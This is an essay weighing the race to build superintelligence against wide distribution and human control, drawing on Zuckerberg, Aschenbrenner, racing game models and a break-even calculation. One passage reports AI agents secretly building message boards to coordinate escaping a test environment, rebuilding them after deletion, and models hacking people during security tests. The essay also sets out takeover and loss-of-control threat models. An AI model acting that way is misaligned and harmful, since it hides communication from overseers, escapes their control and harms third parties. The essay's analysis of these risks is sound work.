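# Racing to build advanced AI, relying on many competing AI systems, and keeping human control

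## The two strategies and the objection to both

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Among those who expect them to succeed, two strategies for a safe outcome have powerful backers. One is to build it before a rival does, and the other is to distribute it so widely that nobody can dominate anybody else. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued for both in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay whose central proposal is "delivering superintelligence to everyone". The technology journalist Casey Newton replied in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of how to distribute power, when the worry is whether people can control the systems at all. Both men have an interest in the debate. Newton points out that Zuckerberg's policy proposals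 suit Meta's business, and discloses that his own fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta competitor.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks | A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division. A superintelligence would have that kind of margin in law, medicine and engineering too. |
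| Frontier model | One of the most capable AI models existing at a given time | This season's fastest racing cars, which next season's will overtake |
| AI agent | An AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, not only by answering questions | A travel agent who books the flights, where a guidebook only describes the place |
| Alignment | Making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what the people responsible for it intend | A babysitter who does what the parents meant, including what they forgot to write down |
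| Open-weight model | A model whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix how it behaves) anyone can download, run and alter | A published recipe: any cook can change it, and its author can't take it back |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better | A workshop that uses its lathes to build more precise lathes, and those to build better ones still |
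| AI race | Competition in which companies or states speed up AI development in order to be ahead of one another | Two newspapers that each print a half-checked story for fear that the other will print first |
| Pacing | Deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without halting development | A speed limit, which slows the traffic and leaves the road open |
| Decisive advantage | A lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals | A supermarket chain rich enough to undercut every other shop in town until they close |
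| Concentration of power | Control of advanced AI by a very small group of people, a company or a government | A town where one family owns the mill, the bank and the newspaper |
| Balance-of-power argument | The claim that many capable AI systems serving different people will check one another and so keep everyone safe | Shops on one street that keep each other's prices down |
| Loss of control | A state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that matter | A car whose brakes and steering have stopped responding, whoever is in the driver's seat |
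| Collective control | The ability of people together, through institutions they can change, to decide how AI is developed and used and to make the decision hold | Tenants who vote on the rules of their building, can vote again next year, and can make the landlord comply |

Zuckerberg has his own definition of alignment. He considers an agent aligned when it shares its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, regardless of what the company that built it would prefer.

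### Getting there first, or spreading it widely

The case for speed starts from the claim that someone will build advanced AI regardless. In May 2015 Sam Altman, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer was "almost definitely not", and he concluded that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from court records. The argument also assumes that whoever builds it first will have lasting influence over what follows, and that the preferred builder would use that influence better than the rival, whether that is Google, as it was for Altman, or China, as it is for Zuckerberg. If these premises hold, delay is itself a danger. Zuckerberg accordingly writes that a policy slowing American model releases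 "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership.

People who want to spread AI widely distrust whoever ends up on top, friend or rival. They want many capable systems in the hands of people whose interests differ, and few rules about who may build or use them, since such rules tend to shut somebody out. Greg Brockman, who founded OpenAI with Altman, Musk and others, described the mechanism in March 2016 in a draft answer to a magazine's fact checker. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). This works only if the systems are close in capability, because the others could not restrain one that was far ahead of them.

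So the strategies can conflict. Racing might give the fastest builder a decisive advantage, which spreading AI widely is meant to prevent. Spreading AI also makes it harder to stay ahead, because a leader's rivals receive whatever it gives away. For example, Chinese developers can download an American open-weight model as easily as American developers can.

A supporter of both strategies can answer that a lead need not be decisive. Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, and that even a two-month advantage is very valuable. A lead of that size may bring a company customers and influence without letting the company overpower anyone. This seems right while leads stay small, but the Meta essay also describes how they might grow. Zuckerberg argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't devote computing power to that work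 will fall behind. He imagines a system that finds ways to get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt. If nobody else had the improvement, about 1% of the world's computing power would match the other 99%.

He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while reserving the "significant majority" of it for people's own goals. But the machines reserved for people would not hold most of the intelligence unless the efficiency gains from self-improvement reached them quickly. The proposal also requires companies that want to prevent a decisive advantage to join the race that could produce one.

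Advocates mostly combine the strategies by applying one to the country, which races, and the other to its companies, which release their models widely. Zuckerberg wants export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories, and faster construction of power stations and data centres at home. He also wants American models, including open ones, to reach billions of people worldwide, and he presents this as the best way to win the national contest. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported that Meta was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would do the same within weeks for a version of Muse Spark 1.2.

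### How the dispute developed

OpenAI's founders wanted both things from the start. A month after his first message, Altman proposed to Musk that they "create the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future". In December 2015 the founders launched OpenAI as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Their announcement, which OpenAI (2015) still hosts, describes AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". At launch that sentence ended "as is possible safely", but the company's page no longer has "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the original ending, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website.

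Within a week the blogger Scott Alexander had published a long objection. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent it to Musk on 2 January 2016, warning that the open approach was "actually very dangerous"; Internal Tech Emails (2026) prints the exchange. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, conceded much of this in his reply. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. It would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI came closer to its goal. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that OpenAI could keep the science to itself. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's words eight years later, when Musk was suing the company, as evidence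 that Musk had understood this all along.

The email distinguishes two meanings of "AI for everyone" that people still confuse. A company can let everyone use a system that it runs and can withdraw, or it can give away the system itself, which it can never take back.

In these letters, the founders mostly feared that a person would use artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, to become a dictator. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk was afraid that Hassabis would become the dictator. Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear, and also feared that the company structure Musk wanted would let him become one.

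The case for speed and few rules gained a movement in May 2022, when the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July, argues that society is too complex for anyone to steer from above, that regulation suppresses the variety adaptation depends on, and that markets will find uses for a new technology better than planners can. It also professes no particular allegiance to biological life, a view that many people who favor similar policies would not share.

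The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a version of the case to a much larger audience. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". His programme, as summarised in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, combined the two strategies: companies large and small should build aggressively, open-source AI should spread without barriers, and Western AI should achieve global dominance. That October he went further in a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", writing, "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). 404 Media noted that he carried the e/acc label in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. By then, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he had the ear of the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer,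 and was due at Schumer's next forum on AI.

Zuckerberg had been making a similar argument for some time. Fortune (2025) quotes a 2024 post in which he defended open-source AI as a way to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He made the argument again in an essay in the summer of 2026, days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

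Meanwhile, in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed a statement calling on the US government to develop better oversight and a framework for slowing AI development, Platformer reports. Some executives had themselves given reasons for such a request. In January, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had published an essay describing two kinds of disaster, one in which people lose control of AI and one in which an autocrat uses it to seize power.

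### Which people hold power, and whether any do

Amodei's two disasters are different problems, and both strategies mainly address the second. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that, two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared, Zuckerberg wrote in an op-ed that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". Asking who will have access treats a superintelligence as a tool and assumes that whoever has it can direct it.

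Alexander (2015) had identified that assumption in *Should AI Be Open?*, in the first week of OpenAI's existence. The founders had discussed what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" got hold of powerful AI. Alexander replied that this would be cause for celebration, because it would mean that at least somebody had worked out how to control a superintelligence. Discussions of whether corporations, villains or everyone would use AI, he wrote, "presuppose that you can use an AI".

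He then described a race between a careful builder, Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. If Dr. Good also publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the system on while she is still testing. The most careless person in the world therefore determines how soon the system is switched on. The example counts against both racing and open release, even if Dr. Amoral has no bad intentions.

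Who drives a car matters only if the steering works. In the same way, a country that wins the race to a system it cannot control has not won power over anything, and a million owners of such systems are no better placed than one. Control by somebody has to come first, but it is not enough by itself, because a dictator with perfectly obedient AI has control and everyone else has lost theirs. Newton accepts this, and calls the concentration of AI power "terrifying".

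Newton's evidence that control is in doubt comes from the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI found that its agents had set up secret message boards, where they coordinated their hacking out of a test environment, and that they rebuilt the boards after the company deleted them. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked people and organisations during routine security tests. These cases are a problem for Andreessen's formula, since the companies owned the systems but for a time did not control them. They still fall well short of a full loss of control. OpenAI discovered the boards, tightened security and paused some internal work with its next model, Astra. But Newton also objects that Zuckerberg does not account for harms that leave no chance to discover and correct them, such as an engineered pandemic.

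Alexander acknowledged that his argument rested on two assumptions. The first was that AI would leap from below human level to far above it in a very short time, and the second was that powerful AI would be hard to control. He thought that if progress was gradual and the systems were manageable, who controls them would be the right thing to worry about and OpenAI's plan would make sense. Progress since then has looked more gradual than he feared, with several companies close behind one another, which counts in favour of OpenAI's founders. The second assumption has held up better, and it does not depend on the first.

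Some supporters of the two strategies address the problem. Andreessen dismisses the idea that AI might decide to kill people as a "category error", arguing that AI is only code. The e/acc notes do not treat lasting human control as a goal. Zuckerberg takes the problem seriously. He calls keeping power over AI itself the "ultimate question" of the balance of power, and doubts that anyone could count on a superintelligence that people do not direct. He argues that billions of people will adopt only agents they can trust, so mass adoption would show that alignment had been solved, and that those agents could then check any system that went wrong.

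Zuckerberg and his critics therefore disagree mainly about order. He expects wide distribution to produce control, while they think wide distribution is safe only once control exists. The critics' argument seems stronger, because mass adoption would show that people trust their agents, and people have trusted many products that later turned out to be dangerous.

Zuckerberg has a strong reply. He says that people who put control first tend to end up proposing that a few institutions hold all the powerful AI. He considers that the greater danger, arguing that absolute power has a poor historical record however enlightened its holder. Putting control first does not strictly require such concentration. The employees who signed the July statement asked for a slower pace and for oversight, and neither amounts to a monopoly. Still, a government able to enforce a slower pace on every company would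 hold considerable power over AI, and somebody would have to be able to check that government.

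## How being first is supposed to make the outcome safer

Many people who want to win the AI race accept that the winner could lose control of what it builds. They think a lead is the best protection against that, because a builder needs to be well ahead of its rivals to have time to stop and check its work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of this argument in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues the opposite case, notes that his forecasts have reportedly influenced American policy circles.

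### The argument in six steps

1. Advanced AI gives whoever has it a large and perhaps decisive advantage.
2. A rival will build it anyway.
3. The rival's victory would be much worse than one's own.
4. Going faster raises the chance of winning.
5. The winner can control what it has built.
6. The winner can spend part of its lead on safety.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as his example of a decisive advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in guided weapons, sensors and stealth. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to do a century's worth of military research in less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years in AI would give as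 large a military advantage as the coalition had. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the side that was behind, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

He expects that once China's leaders grasp what is at stake, they will compete with a plan to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". In the decade before he wrote, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he considered security at American laboratories so weak that theft would be trivial. He fears a Chinese victory because a dictator with perfectly obedient robot police would not have to worry about coups or uprisings, and might rule forever. He says he doesn't know what the right values are and wants to keep a world in which people can discover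 their mistakes, so this part of his argument doesn't assume that American values are correct.

He thinks the lead matters for safety because at some point the builder ought to slow down, perhaps for six months, or divert much of its computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead could do that, but one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety". Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere, in return for safety rules and limits on who may build such systems.

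Others hold parts of this view. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They also quote the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title and states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this slogan in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and complain that his administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. A government that wants only to win accepts the first four steps of Aschenbrenner's argument but leaves out the part that was supposed to make winning safe.

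### Whether a lead would be decisive

The Gulf War shows how much a technological lead of decades can matter, but it is less clear how much a lead of months would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering AI systems by capability. A country with a level 30 system might be able to overpower one with a level 15 system but not one with a level 29 system. In that case, reaching a given level first would not be enough, and the leader would need to be far ahead.

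Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why being first in AI might not bring military dominance. Returns to extra data and computing power may diminish, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A rival can also steal the model. AI companies stand at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where level five would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that can't steal the model might sabotage or bomb the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt, from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that AI would quickly lead to military dominance. On that view, an army's strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the important weapons, and somebody still has to manufacture them. Rendall and colleagues discuss the political scientist James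 Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

The best reply is that recursive self-improvement could widen a small lead before a rival had time to copy anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this is possible, and that much depends on whether the gains shrink with each round of improvement. They answer that a process this fast would also be the hardest to supervise, so the advantage might not belong to any person or government. That seems right, but it concerns whether the winner keeps control and doesn't show that the advantage would be small.

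### How large the American lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The figures from 2026 are harder to reconcile. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But in a test of hacking ability by the British and American governments, K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according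 to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Zhou (2026), however, reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that K3 came fourth of 189 models in a broad comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, beat GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 on a different cybersecurity test.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3's successor took 93 days to match a closed American model, though on another index it was still 11 to 12 points below the best ones.

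Most of this evidence fits a lead of three to nine months, depending on the task, which is well short of the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. The lead could be larger among unreleased models, since all these tests cover models that outsiders can use.

### Copying, and what speed can buy

The lead stays short partly because rivals copy the leader. The cheapest method is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires no break-in because the stronger model's owner sells those outputs to customers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distillation on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms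 of use. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Sources disagree about how much it matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official said Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The dispute matters to the case for speed because, if Chinese companies learn mainly from American models or steal them, building a better American model sooner helps both sides. America could lengthen its lead without building faster by guarding its models, policing distillation and restricting chip exports. Aschenbrenner himself asks for tighter security before anything else. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, which suggests that such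 measures may already be working. But the American government has not applied them consistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Looser safety rules would probably add little to America's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "too small to matter", so small that nobody can be sure whether it helps or hurts. This argument applies better to testing and reporting rules than to a long pause, which could use up a lead of a few months.

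### Whether China is racing

Racing makes most sense if the rival is certain to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as having the main aim in AI of reaching AGI before others, and in 2025 they didn't think anyone was doing that. Governments were investing comparatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away the weights of strong models, which nobody in an all-out race would do. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found no support in China's public rhetoric or spending for the idea that it was racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote that paper too, so it is not independent support for their earlier one.

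Chinese sources from the second half of 2026 show China competing hard, but mostly for goals other than superintelligence. In August Tang Jie of Tsinghua University called AGI the commanding height of future industry, admitted that China was behind, and asked for a joint push by government, companies and users of the technology, according to Guangming Online's *坚定不移探索通用人工智能发展的中国道路* (2026). On 25 November the military's news site, China Military Online, published *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026), a commentary telling the armed forces that they had no choice but to strive for first place in intelligent warfare, since whoever is half a beat slow will struggle to catch up. This is very close to the American argument for racing, but the commentary is about drones, data links and targeting, and doesn't mention superintelligence.

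Chinese official writing about AI in general puts more weight on safety and wide access. Guangming Daily's *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026) quotes President Xi asking how people will get along with machines that have begun to think, and urges countries to guard against losing control of AI. On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

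*Qiushi* can be read in two ways. A leadership that believes AI might escape control has a reason to cooperate, but because it also believes in the intelligence explosion, it may conclude that it must not come second. Aschenbrenner predicted the second reaction. Some Chinese companies now openly pursue self-improvement. The same post reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Its author's impression is that these companies have come to believe in AGI, but not yet in superintelligence.

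There is little evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate everyone else. There is good evidence that China will keep building more capable systems, and its companies might reach superintelligence even if the government never makes it a national goal. It is therefore more plausible that China will build superintelligence whatever other countries do than that it is racing to get there first, and a delay of a few months looks dangerous only if China is racing.

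*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account of an AI race helps create the danger it describes, because treating AI as a matter of national survival justifies emergency measures and makes a common human interest harder to defend. Aschenbrenner could answer that rising profits and visible progress will alert Beijing whatever Americans write. Both could be true, since profits might lead Chinese leaders to invest and American talk of dominance might lead them to hurry.

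### What each side gains by holding back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. They start with the payoffs as a supporter of racing would see them, then revise them three times. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Each country, if both hold back | A country that races alone | A country that holds back alone | Each country, if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
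| The supporter's view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In the last row, a country does best by matching the other's choice, so two countries that trust each other can both hold back safely.

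Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row. This is only barely true, because a country that races there still never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. So their case for restraint depends on the last revision, and therefore on whether the two countries can find a form of cooperation that each can check and enforce. They decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain its rival would race regardless. They think no country is in that position, because its own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

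Aschenbrenner considers such an agreement fanciful. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, and a cheat who built a few more gained nothing. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a cheat could win everything with one secret project. The objection is good if that premise holds, but it is much weaker if leads are short and rivals copy quickly, because a cheat would gain less and the others would have time to respond.

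### What a race adds to the danger

The dangers in the second row include more than AI escaping human control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI could take over. A group with obedient AI could use it to dominate everyone else. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting there first. Many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse. People could also gradually hand over decisions until they had no influence left. Solving alignment would remove only the first danger. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and new habits, which faster computers do little to speed up.

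Rendall and colleagues think that losing control of AI could be far worse than any other result of a race, but they also warn that a race could lead to war. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two countries might each believe they would win. A state that feared permanent defeat might attack first, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a crisis. War may be less likely, they add, because both leading countries have nuclear weapons and politicians may regard superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". This is a problem for his argument, because the more decisive an advantage superintelligence would give, the less likely China is to wait while America builds it.

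Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view of stability in "Racing toward clarity", a 2025 essay for the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who think AGI could make war less likely, because AGI might be less prone to the errors and emotions that distort human judgment in a crisis. That could be true of a finished system that both sides trusted, but it is less reassuring about the years before, when each side would have a partly reliable system and little time to test it.

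### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Aschenbrenner's plan requires the leader to give up some of its advantage just when that advantage seems most valuable. If its lead were seven months, which is Epoch AI's average, his six-month delay would leave it one month ahead.

Even if the United States is ahead of China, each American company decides for itself whether to slow down. Several are close behind one another, so one that stopped for six months to work on alignment would lose its place to an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up. The country can use its lead for safety work only if the government, or an agreement among the companies, slows all of them together. The case for racing therefore depends on the kind of coordination that its supporters often oppose, although this should be easier to arrange between American companies than between Washington and Beijing.

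Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why the ability to stop matters. A builder is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range it knows how to handle. Tests can show that the next system will fall outside that range, but the warning is useless to a builder who can't stop. Racing also leaves less time to learn. If development runs twice as fast, researchers can study each generation of models for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it.

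Supporters of speed reply that alignment researchers need powerful models, both to study and to do some of the work, so slowing AI development also slows safety research. This argument has some merit, but it supports building the next model and then working with it for a while before building another, and a race prevents that pause.

Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly might produce a dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner fears what a single ruler would do with superintelligence, and that danger doesn't depend on the ruler's nationality.

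### A break-even calculation

A small calculation shows how these disagreements interact. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Give one's own victory, with the system under control, a value of 1, and a loss of control a value of 0. Let v be the value of a rival's victory if the rival keeps control, w the chance of winning, and p the chance that the winner, whoever it is, loses control. Racing pays if

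(1 − p_race) × (w_race + (1 − w_race) × v) > (1 − p_slow) × (w_slow + (1 − w_slow) × v)

Suppose that going slower gives a 50% chance of winning and a 5% chance of losing control, and that racing raises the chance of winning to 80%. If a rival's victory is worth half as much as one's own and losing control is worth nothing, going slower is worth 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. Racing is worth 0.9 × (1 − p_race), where p_race is the chance of losing control when racing, so it is better only if p_race is below about 21%. If a rival's victory is worth 0.8 times one's own, p_race must be below about 11%.

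| Value of a rival's victory (v) | Highest acceptable risk if racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80% | The same, if only from 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 41% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 7% |
| 1 (as good as one's own) | 5% | 5% |

The top row shows how reasonable people could accept a frightening risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". On these numbers, someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction should accept a risk of up to 41%. The lower rows apply to people who are more doubtful that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, since coming second matters less if the winner can't dominate the loser.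 The columns further to the right apply to people who expect more copying, which reduces the lead a country can gain by moving faster.

If racing makes the rival race just as hard, the chance of winning stays at 50%, and racing is worthwhile only if it is safer than going slowly. Aschenbrenner would say it can be safer if America gets far enough ahead to stop. His argument then depends on America winning easily, and a close race would be the worst case in his view too.

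The formula leaves out war, which counts against racing. It also leaves out whatever people lose by waiting.

### The cost of waiting

The argument from delay would apply even if only one country could build advanced AI. It holds that AI might cure diseases, slow ageing and make people now alive richer, and that if it could, every year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented. Some advocates of faster AI consider this a better reason for speed than any geopolitical one, because the sick and the old are already alive, while nobody can predict how a decision made today will affect the distant future.

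The usual reply is that extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, a loss so large that even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth any delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument well before the present race. Advocates of speed answer that an AI that destroyed humanity could build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid might leave the universe empty. They still regard that as a disaster for the eight billion people who would die, and conclude that one should weigh those deaths against the ones faster medicine would prevent.

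They estimate that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, or about 100 million for each year. One percentage point of extinction risk equates to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, so a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk by a little more than one point. Waiting ten years to remove one point of risk would do far more harm than good, but waiting one year to remove ten points would be well worth it. The advocates accept both conclusions. They favour speed because they think the risk is low and that waiting would hardly reduce it.

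Their evidence is that aeroplanes, cars and anaesthetics became safer through use, as people found and fixed their faults, and that AI models have become more reliable in the same way. This is persuasive for faults that people can survive and trace, but if an AI escaped correction, people would not get to build an improved version. The estimate of lives lost is also generous, because it assumes that advanced AI would start preventing most deaths from disease and old age as soon as it existed, although new treatments would still have to be tested, manufactured and delivered to patients.

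The break-even calculation should include the value lost by waiting. If delay destroyed 5% of the value of the slower course, the limit would rise from 21% to about 25%. That strengthens the case for speed, but a modest change in how bad a rival's victory would be affects the limit more.

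## How competition lowers safety in models and in an experiment

The break-even calculation treated the danger of racing as a fixed number. In a real race, the danger depends on how careful each builder is, which depends on what each expects the others to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this could lead to disaster even if nobody wanted one. A journal published the paper in 2016, and many later models build on it.

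### A race between teams

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

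A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. (The value v in the break-even calculation is 1 − e.) At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The spread μ measures how much talent matters. If μ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever the teams do about safety. If μ is small, a team can win by taking a little more risk.

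Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so every team faces the same choice. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. We look for a safety level s that no team would want to leave if all the others chose it. If all n teams choose s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

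1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are.
2. Winning is worth s to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

The team has no reason to move when gain and cost are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, and therefore

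s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

With μ = 1, two fully hostile teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five such teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Two teams with half that enmity choose full safety.

Two hostile teams can't stay at full safety because each could improve its odds by cutting its own safety. At full safety, each would have a 50% chance of a good outcome. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5% of the time, and its AI would work in 90% of those wins, so its chance of a good outcome would rise to about 54%. The other team would then cut its own safety. Both stop cutting at 0.5, where each has only a 25% chance of a good outcome.

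### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, strong teams take more precautions and weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. A fully hostile team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose more, the second team would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

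| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
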